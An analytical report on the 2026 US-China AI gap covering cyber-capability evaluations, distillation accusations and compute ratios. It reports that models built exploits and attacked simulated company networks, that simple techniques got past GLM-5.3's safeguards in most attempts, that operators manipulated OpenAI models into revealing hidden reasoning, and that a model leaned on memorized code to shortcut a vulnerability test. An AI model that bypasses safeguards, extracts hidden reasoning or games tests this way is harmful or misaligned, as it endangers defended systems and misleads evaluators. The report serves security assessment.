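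The real lag is the measured lag plus the time the American lab held its matching model before release, minus the time the Chinese lab held its own. If CAISI measures a lag of eight months, and the American lab waited four months and the Chinese lab one, the real lag was 11 months. If the American lab waited one month and the Chinese lab four, it was five months. Raschka similarly warns that labs may have reached a given score earlier with private models.

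Few people who know how long these waits are have a reason to publish that information. JPMorganChase points out that neither government nor the companies gain much by disclosing their progress or difficulties. The bank had tested Mythos or similar models itself, but it left what it learned out of its report and used only public sources.

The best-known withheld model, Mythos, is American, which suggests that public rankings in mid-2026 understated the American lead. But Anthropic had announced Mythos and let some outsiders use it. If a Chinese lab had kept a strong model completely secret, outsiders would not know about it, so the lack of a known Chinese equivalent is only weak evidence that none existed.

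## Cyber capability, where the gap matters most to security officials

Governments measure hacking ability separately because a model can be dangerous at hacking without being the best at anything. Comparing each country's top model helps in judging national strength, but people who protect the computers of hospitals and power companies want to know when criminals will have a model that can break into them, even if America has a stronger one.

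The leading Chinese models are open-weight, which also matters more for cyber capability than for other capabilities. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. Britain's AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as "preparation time", in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix their systems before attackers get similar abilities. A lag of four months instead of eight halves the time defenders have.

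### The jump in American models in April

Epoch AI distinguishes between the hacking skills of finding weaknesses in software and exploit development, which is turning a weakness into a working attack. Models became good at finding weaknesses well before they could exploit them reliably.

Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, almost never built an exploit without help. In one experiment, it tried to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, which Firefox's developers had since fixed, and succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April and released only to selected defenders, produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment.

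UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the same progress in hours of human work. The institute estimates how long an expert would need for each of its hacking tasks, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In February the institute estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, so the tests were too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

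The doubling time gives a rough idea of what a lag means in practice. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is *m* months behind can handle tasks shorter than the leader's by a factor of

2^(*m*/4.7).

The factor is about 1.8 for a four-month lag and 2.8 for a seven-month lag. If the doubling time fell to three months, even a four-month lag would mean a factor of 2.5.

### AISI's July study

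In July, AISI published its first public estimate of the lag, based on two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

On these tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

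The other kind of test required a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network by itself. AISI reported results for "The Last Ones", a network of about 20 machines where the attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

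AISI put the lag at four to seven months based on these results, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4, which did worse on the network than an American model released seven months earlier.

In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, connects the longer lag on the network with a common suspicion among AI developers that open models can look strong but do less well on unfamiliar problems. AISI is more cautious, because it had only a few simulated networks and couldn't tell whether a model had stalled because the next step was too hard or because it had lost track of a long plan.

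CAISI's tests produced similar results. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but judged its overall ability to be similar to that of an American model that was six months old. Chinese models had not always done relatively well at hacking, which was one of V4's weak areas in CAISI's spring evaluation.

The private security companies Graphistry and Semgrep each found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But their tests covered investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities, while the American models' major advance that spring was in exploiting vulnerabilities.

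AISI and CAISI had both found GLM-5.2 comparable to models released before that advance. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would make the same advance.

### Kimi K3 in July

Kimi K3 seemed likely to repeat it. Specialists disagreed about whether the model was a few weeks or several months behind US models overall, and officials were worried. The joint assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July was reassuring on this point. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the exact scores on ExploitBench, the main test.

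| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Most severe result on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 tasks | – | 20 of 41 tasks |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, was one of two harder tests that became available soon after Mythos Preview. Anthropic had found the existing public tests too easy for the model. ExploitBench's 41 tasks use known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Models earn credit for partial progress. The most severe result is "arbitrary code execution", which means an attacker can make the target run any program.

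The 32% score makes Kimi K3 look closer to the American models than it was, because all of it came from partial progress. Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most severe result in all 41 attempts, so its true success rate on tasks like these was probably below about 7%, while the American models succeeded roughly half the time.

Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network, where it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models had succeeded six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to estimate Kimi K3's success rate precisely, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way into the network.

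The network was weakly defended. It had no staff trying to stop the attack, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had made sure there was a route through it. Every model had these advantages, so they don't explain the American lead, but a real company with a competent security team would be harder to attack than the results suggest.

Because of the way Moonshot's Kimi K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests on it, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. Other models' ratings also drew on tests of other skills. This may also have made Kimi K3 look worse, because ExploitBench tests exploit development, probably the worst single skill on which to judge a Chinese model in July. The best American models had just improved greatly at it. The institutes gave Kimi K3's rating a wider margin of error, but that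 doesn't correct for the choice of skill.

The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards so they wouldn't refuse tasks. That makes sense for comparing the two countries' technology, but an ordinary criminal who opens an account with an American company gets the version with safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. The difference between what a criminal could get from Kimi K3 and from an American model was therefore smaller than the table implies, and for some requests Kimi K3 may have been more useful.

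Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed reported. AISI had said it would then give the model the same tests as GLM-5.2 and V4, but it had apparently not published the results by early December.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn tests

The reassurance lasted about three weeks, until Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

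Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. All the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to solve problems and follow instructions. The company wrote on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as it did more of this training. If that is right, outsiders can't safely predict a Chinese model's hacking ability from the previous one's, even when both use the same base model.

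Three organisations reported ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3, and they agree fairly well:

- Z.ai reported 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, according to Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters in August.
- CAISI's result, published on 17 September, was about 9.8 points out of 16, or 61%. It gave the model three tries at each task and counted the best.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute reported 8.34 points out of 16 on 30 October, or 52%, with one try per task.

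The Japanese and American figures come from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Kimi K3 was 44 percentage points behind the leading American models' average of 76.2%. GLM-5.3, announced four weeks after Kimi K3, was 15 to 24 points behind that average, depending on whose score is right. The 15-point figure probably understates the gap, because GLM-5.3 had three tries.

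GLM-5.3 also achieved the most severe category of result, which Kimi K3 had fallen well short of. The Japanese institute found that it reached the top level on eight of the 41 tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of those. GLM-5.2 never reached the top level, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached it once. Opus 4.8 is a poor measure of the American frontier in hacking, though, because Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted organisations. The leading American models in the July test achieved arbitrary code execution on 20 tasks.

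The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. According to the logs, GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings, which mainly controlled whether the model had access to its own earlier reasoning, and GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

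Low scores for Chinese models are somewhat less convincing than high ones, because a model can fail for reasons unrelated to ability but can't easily fake a working exploit when a program runs the code to check it. AISI said that its July setup had probably underestimated open models slightly, because it had not tried to tune the tests to them. An attacker with the weights can keep adjusting the setup for as long as they like.

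High scores may also overstate a model's ability. The flaws in ExploitBench are already public, so a model's training data may have included the fixes, or even the exploits. The Japanese institute ran V8 without the other protections that surround it in a real browser.

*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tests a model under more realistic conditions. Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before users receive the update that contains it. Lee found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits before the update arrived, and it did so for six releases of the Firefox browser at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. This doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can discover unknown flaws, but criminals don't always need unknown flaws, and they can easily afford $1,000.

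### Longer attacks

The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several interdependent stages. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model. It had seen similar progress in closed models beginning with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 only matched GPT-5.2, it was eight months behind on this kind of attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

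Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 found flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had used code it memorized in training. Comparing the altered code with the memorized original can reveal the change, which makes the test easier than finding a flaw in unfamiliar software. Irregular had seen closed models do this too. This use of memorized code is a reason to be careful with Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 is the best of all models on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities.

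Z.ai's own figures suggest that the American lead grows when models have more time. In a test of exploit development, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours, 58% as many as Mythos 5, which completed 181. After six hours the totals were 130 and 247, or 53%. AISI had found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which was further behind on the long simulated attack than on short tasks.

### Is China still six months behind in hacking?

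In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint investigation into Chinese models. They concluded that the assumption that these models were "safely six months behind" America's best no longer held in some fields vital to national security, above all cybersecurity, and called for new rules.

Their main public evidence was what Anthropic and CAISI had published in September. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help, and that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The committees described GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too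 dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and governments come to see open Chinese models as dangerous. The CAISI and Japanese tests independently confirm that GLM-5.3 was a big step forward, but they don't establish that it equalled Mythos Preview. The comparison also depends on which version of Mythos Preview is used, because UK AISI found a later version clearly better than the first, including at attacking simulated networks.

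The table sets the committees' claim against the available estimates. It counts the lag up to the Chinese model's announcement or release.

| Chinese model | Who tested it, and on what | American match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro, April | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | AISI, short tasks | Opus 4.6, February | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | AISI, simulated network | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
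| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI, hacking overall | Opus 4.6, February | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August | Barry, Epoch AI's cyber index | best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, August | Fasano and colleagues, building exploits | Mythos Preview, April | about 4 months |

The committees are right that nobody should count on a six-month lag. Three of the six estimates are about four months, and another is five. AISI had already measured a lag of four to seven months in July, and the estimates for GLM-5.3 fall in the same range, so the table doesn't show a sudden drop in the autumn. Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 level with the American models of January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. That is compatible with Anthropic's comparison, which covered one skill in which GLM-5.3 had improved unusually fast.

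The committees' figure of five months measures the time from the announcement of Mythos Preview to Anthropic's September report. GLM-5.3 appeared four months after the announcement, and its weights were due about two weeks later. Defenders who first heard of Mythos Preview in April therefore had less than five months before anyone could download a model with some of the same abilities.

The bigger problem with the old assumption is that it treated a six-month lag as safe, rather than that it put the lag at six months. Whether such a lag is safe depends on what American models could do six months earlier. In August, the comparison was with the models of February, when Opus 4.6 almost never built an exploit by itself. By October, it was with Mythos Preview. Even if China had stayed exactly six months behind, open models would have reached a level that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release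 only two months after GLM-5.3 did.

Attackers may not need the best Chinese model either. The committees point to breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions within a few days in late September and early October. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool built in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's V4 trailed GLM-5.2 in both kinds of AISI test. The case doesn't show how much of the work the model did, or whether a skilled attacker would have got in without it. It is therefore weak evidence about the size of the gap, though better evidence that a bank can't rely on there being one.

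Some testers had warned earlier against assuming that Chinese models are always inferior. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) made that argument in April, using GLM-5.1's hacking ability as the example. The committees may also have stronger evidence than they could publish, since they received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report.

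By the time of publication, GLM-5.3 was about three months old. Unless a newer Chinese model was better at hacking, China's lag at the frontier had grown to between seven and ten months. That lag matters if American and Chinese intelligence agencies are competing to find the same flaws, but it doesn't protect a company whose software GLM-5.3 can already exploit.

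## How much of China's progress is copied from American models

Soon after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models".

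The LessWrong forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from China's own chips, researchers and data, and ones derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. It focuses on distillation because that may contribute a lot and looks relatively fixable. Once American labs block the copying, the gap between the two countries should widen if the copied share is large and stay about the same if it is small.

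### How distillation works

A lab that wants to distil a rival's model goes through roughly four steps:

1. It gets access to the stronger model (the teacher), usually through the paid interface that programmers use.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of questions about the skills it wants, such as coding.
3. It collects the answers and throws out the bad ones, such as code that doesn't run.
4. It trains its own model (the student) to give the same answers.

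In the last step, the student reads a question *x* and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more likely. In other words, it minimises

loss = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the teacher's answer. If the student gave that token a 10% chance, it adds 2.3 to the loss. At 90%, it adds only 0.1.

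In distillation, the loss is lowest when the student model answers exactly as the teacher would, so training doesn't reward a better answer. Removing the teacher's mistakes from the training data can make the student a little better than the teacher, but it doesn't teach the student to answer questions the teacher never gets right. Copying also causes a delay. If a lab needs three months to collect answers, train on them and release the result, it will be at least three months behind on whatever it copies. Distillation may therefore help a follower catch up, but it probably won't take it into the lead.

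An exception arises when a lab uses another company's model to grade answers rather than to supply them. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude this way for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favour the ones that score well. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, so the model being trained could in principle overtake the one grading it.

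Distillation also tends to help most on the kinds of questions the lab asked the stronger model. Labs naturally ask about skills that customers want and well-known benchmarks measure, so their models may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Long tasks are a particular problem because a model trained mostly on a stronger model's successful attempts has had little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. This might be why GLM-5.2 stalled partway through UK AISI's simulated network attack. But a weak result on a new test doesn't prove copying, since some American models also did much worse on CAISI's held-out software test.

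The Decoder used the same idea to explain why Kimi K3 did so well on general benchmarks but so badly at building exploits. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming but very little hacking. But only a month later, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did much better on the same hacking test, which Z.ai credited to its own post-training. Either a Chinese lab can develop these skills without copying them directly, or some of these skills come with general coding ability.

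### The accusations in numbers

Anthropic has published most of the figures. Its first large disclosure, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), attributes over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) gives the June figures for Alibaba. The September figures come from *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Internazionale's copy of a Reuters story, and from Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

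| Disclosed in 2026 | Developer accused | Exchanges with Claude | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading and politically safe answers |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agents, coding and vision; hundreds of accounts |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents and use of tools |
| June | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June; almost 25,000 accounts |
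| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July; more than 3,500 accounts |
| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | – |

The two Alibaba figures overlap by about five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The earlier figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. If that rate was steady until 5 June, Alibaba's traffic must have averaged about 2.3 million a day after that to reach the later total. That is possible, since Anthropic reported a peak of nearly three million, but Anthropic may also have found older traffic it had missed in June.

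Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through proxy services that resell access. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting Claude's answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model.

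By September Anthropic was alleging a different method, in which Moonshot and DeepSeek sent Claude their own customers' live conversations, some containing sensitive information, and trained on the responses. This is probably harder to catch, because Anthropic looks for thousands of near-identical requests about one narrow skill, while real customers ask about many different things.

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort to extract the hidden reasoning its models produce before they answer. This reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows how the model reached its answer. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing it, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot.

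### What outsiders can check

The counts depend almost entirely on Anthropic's own claims. Anthropic explained how it traced the accounts, for example by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but its February disclosure includes no logs that anyone else could examine. Even SCSP, which wants stronger protection for American models, calls the numbers allegations that nobody has independently verified. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI had offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

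The House committees wrote that federal investigations had found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' outputs. This finding would be valuable confirmation if the investigators had their own evidence, but the committees' foreword doesn't explain how the investigators reached it. The committees also consulted American AI developers, so some of the evidence may have come from them.

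The best independent evidence of copying comes from Chinese sources. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (Reuters, 2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train models on the output of leading American ones. Since Chinese organisations produced these documents themselves, it's hard to dismiss the practice as an American fabrication. The documents are much weaker evidence of how much the practice improved the best Chinese models.

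Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports export controls, and argued in February that distillation strengthens the case for them. Still, its account is detailed, and OpenAI reported something similar. It seems safe to conclude that several Chinese labs copied from American models on a large scale.

It's much harder to say what the Chinese labs gained, and the number of exchanges isn't a good guide. In February, Anthropic counted about 87 times as many from MiniMax as from DeepSeek, yet in the spring DeepSeek's V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated. Anthropic can count only the traffic it detects on its own models, so DeepSeek may have copied more than this, or copied from other companies' models.

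A small number of good examples can also improve a model a lot. When DeepSeek used R1 to improve smaller models in early 2025, it needed about 800,000 examples. The exchanges Anthropic traced to DeepSeek come to less than a fifth of that, while Alibaba's come to nearly 190 times as many.

Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's flagship until June, so Moonshot probably had less than seven weeks with Fable before it released Kimi K3. That is enough time to add Fable's answers to the last stages of training, but not to build a model of K3's size around them, so Kratsios's accusation is plausible only for those last stages. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), did mention one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. The campaign OpenAI described began in the first week of July, about two weeks before K3 came out, so it was more likely meant for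 a later model.

### The Chinese side

The accused companies have mostly avoided the subject. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions in September, and neither did Moonshot in November. DeepSeek did address an older suspicion that R1 had learned from OpenAI's models. In material that Nature published with the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs. They acknowledged that the web pages in their training data included text written by OpenAI's models, so R1 might have learned from it indirectly.

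Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and American labs routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Reuters notes that it isn't illegal. The American complaint is that Chinese labs did it without permission, allegedly using false accounts, breaking the terms of service and getting round Anthropic's ban on customers in China.

Some Chinese advances also can't have come from distillation, at least not from collecting a model's answers, because those answers reveal very little about how its developers built it. DeepSeek's engineers, for example, couldn't have learned how to make V4 Pro cheaper to run on long texts by asking Claude questions about coding. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation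 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the claim holds up, that gain came from engineering rather than imitation.

SCSP likewise recognises real Chinese engineering gains and warns that benchmark scores can't separate them from the effects of copying. A reasonable guess is that Chinese labs themselves do most of the work on the underlying models and copy mainly in post-training. Anthropic says they targeted skills such as coding, using tools and working as agents, which models largely acquire at that stage and which many of the harder benchmarks of 2026 tested. Copying could therefore be a small part of the work and still account for a good deal of a model's score.

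### Attempts to stop it

American labs have done more to counter distillation than the government has. In February Anthropic said it was building systems to detect suspicious patterns, sharing technical information with other labs and cloud companies, and checking more carefully who opened educational, research and start-up accounts. In November OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described an approach that combines changes to how the company trains its models, safeguards on individual requests, and investigations of coordinated campaigns. OpenAI also considers distillation a safety problem, because stolen reasoning could help others build models that are good at hacking.

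The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, dates the serious crackdown to September. According to Chinese researchers, the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models now put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. The fingerprint is a slight bias in word choice. It doesn't prevent copying, but a model trained on the text may pick it up, which would help the original model's developer prove where the training data came from. Weaker answers make the copied data worse, but honest customers whom the lab wrongly suspects also get them without knowing it.

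In Washington, the House committees recommended sharing more threat information and penalising "illicit extraction". Officials had already raised the possibility of sanctions in July, after Kimi K3 came out. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres is mainly about chips, but it could also limit distillation if Anthropic is right that copying at scale requires advanced chips.

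So far a Chinese lab can get around American labs' defences by switching to models that are easier to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had started distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot may lose little by switching, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon is not far behind Claude Fable 5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index. A crackdown can't work very well unless all the leading American labs take part. And if one Chinese lab still manages to distil an American model and publishes the weights of its own, the other Chinese labs can learn from that model instead of an American one.

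### The nine-month forecast

Researchers at DeepSeek made the best-known forecast of what a crackdown would do. In internal discussions in October, they estimated that the American lead could grow to nine months, from about three to six, if distillation became impossible. Parekh takes this from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*, published in late November. The nine-month forecast that Ahmed published two days later is probably the same estimate.

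People inside a Chinese lab know better than most how much it depends on American models, and the researchers had less reason in private to make their company look good or alarm Washington. But the estimate is second-hand, and Parekh doesn't report how the researchers calculated it.

Suppose Chinese models normally improve as fast as American ones, and a third of their progress comes from copying. If the copying stopped and nothing replaced it, Chinese models would improve at two-thirds of the American pace, so their lag would grow by a third of a month every month. The lag would take nine months to grow from six months to nine, and 18 months to grow from three to nine. If only a tenth of the progress came from copying, the same increases would take two and a half years and five years.

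The lag also wouldn't have to keep growing. Chinese labs could pay people to write training examples or let their models learn more by trial and error. Both cost more and take longer than copying, so the lag might grow by a few months and then level off. That seems closer to what the DeepSeek researchers meant, since they gave a specific number of months.

There are some early signs of a slowdown. Reuters' source said that the new safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters. One of The Business Times' sources said that better protection against distillation was part of the reason, and that the new computing rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Tencent also announced a delay that month. However, in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, the analyst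 Wei Sun blames the chip restrictions for the general slowdown and doesn't mention the new safeguards.

The scores are harder to interpret. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell further behind on Artificial Analysis's index between late October and early December, but only because American labs had released better models. MiniMax's M4 came out about three months after the crackdown began and scored far higher than M3 had. MiniMax may have collected its data before September or found another model to copy from.

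Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 should be a better test of how much China's progress depends on copying, because more of their training will have happened since American models became harder to copy. If either model disappoints, it will be difficult to tell whether its developer had too few of Claude's answers to train on or too few Nvidia chips.

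## Whether computing power will decide how the gap moves

Chinese labs can collect answers from a rival's models within weeks, but they can't copy its computing power in the same way. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), written for the research group Forethought, argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, and that this matters more than its lead of a few months in models. Parrack uses the figure to argue that the United States has room to slow down. It also matters for forecasts, because if compute decides the race, this year's scores are a poor guide to the gap in 2028.

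Anthropic makes a similar case with two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington tightens export controls and keeps its advantage, and in the other it leaves the loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up. The House Select Committee on the CCP likewise blames China's shortcomings in chipmaking equipment for its weaker chips, its dependence on foreign cloud services and its lagging models.

### What more chips buy

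The most obvious benefit of more chips is a larger training run. If chips worked together perfectly, 90,000 of them could do in 30 days what 30,000 do in 90. A lab could instead run all 90,000 for 90 days and put three times as much computation into the model.

Labs use chips for more than large training runs, though. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) points out that even American companies had used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. The rest lets them try more approaches and serve more customers. Labs also increasingly use AI systems as researchers, and a lab with more compute can run more of them.

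The returns diminish. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. If research speed is proportional to compute raised to some power *a*, these two numbers give

*a* = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51.

A lab's speed therefore rises roughly with the square root of its compute, so it needs about four times the chips to work twice as fast.

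If American labs worked 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs and nothing else differed, China's lag would grow by 1 − 1/1.9, or about 0.47 months, every month. Over three years, that would add 17 months. In Epoch AI's series, the lag has moved between four and 14 months since 2023 without growing steadily.

One explanation is that followers have an easier job, since they can read published methods, copy outputs and skip ideas that failed. Another is that AI did little of the research until recently, so the advantage has only begun to matter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts AI's role in research at the centre of the dispute over chip controls. Anthropic and its allies think AI that can build its own successors may give the leader a decisive advantage, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang plays it down as another step in normal development. The record since 2023 favours Huang, but people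 did the research for most of that period.

### How many times China's compute?

Parrack's nine-to-one ratio covers each country's AI compute for all purposes, including research and everyday use. Parrack also derives a 17-to-one ratio for the compute left after research. Suppose China has one unit of compute and America has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. America then has 8.5 units left, 17 times China's 0.5. If three American labs each used half a unit for research, the ratio would be 15 to one.

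Comparing national totals can be misleading if one country concentrates its chips. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. If five American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 1.8 times as much compute as a single Chinese project using all of China's. By the square-root rule, each would work only about a third faster. This is an extreme case, because the Chinese project would have to take chips away from every other user.

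Other estimates give quite different ratios, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, May 2025 | Total compute capacity, 77% against 12% | 6.4 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | All AI compute | about 9 |
| Rhodium Group, December 2026 | Compute installed in the United States against all compute available to Chinese firms | about 6 |
| Epoch AI, for 2026 | Nvidia's output of AI compute against Huawei's | about 26 |

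Rhodium's definition includes all the computing power Chinese firms can use, in any country, and this alone could explain why its figure differs from Parrack's. If China has one unit of computing power at home and America has nine, and Chinese firms rent another half unit in Malaysia or Singapore, the ratio falls from nine to six. Counting American companies' own data centres abroad would raise the ratio again.

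The unit used to measure compute also has problems. Researchers usually count in "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that the figure is a chip's peak number of operations per second divided by the H100's. Peak speed leaves out memory and software, both weak points of Chinese chips, so the count probably overstates China's compute. But smuggled chips are easy to miss, which could make it too low. ChinaTalk adds that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless providers have to identify their customers.

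Even good counts go out of date quickly. *US vs China*, an anonymous online compilation, gives Epoch's March 2025 figures as 850,000 H100-equivalents in America and 110,000 in China. Those figures covered only the compute Epoch could track, and Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is about 27 times the American figure. No one can estimate the current ratio of American to Chinese compute much more precisely than between six and nine to one.

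### What the investment figures leave out

Stanford's AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. People often cite this ratio alongside the compute figures, but it covers only private investment.

The Chinese figure leaves out state support, which AI companies receive through government investment funds, subsidies and cheap electricity. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee devoted an annex of their November report to this support. Even another $19 billion a year in public money would bring the ratio down from 23 to nine.

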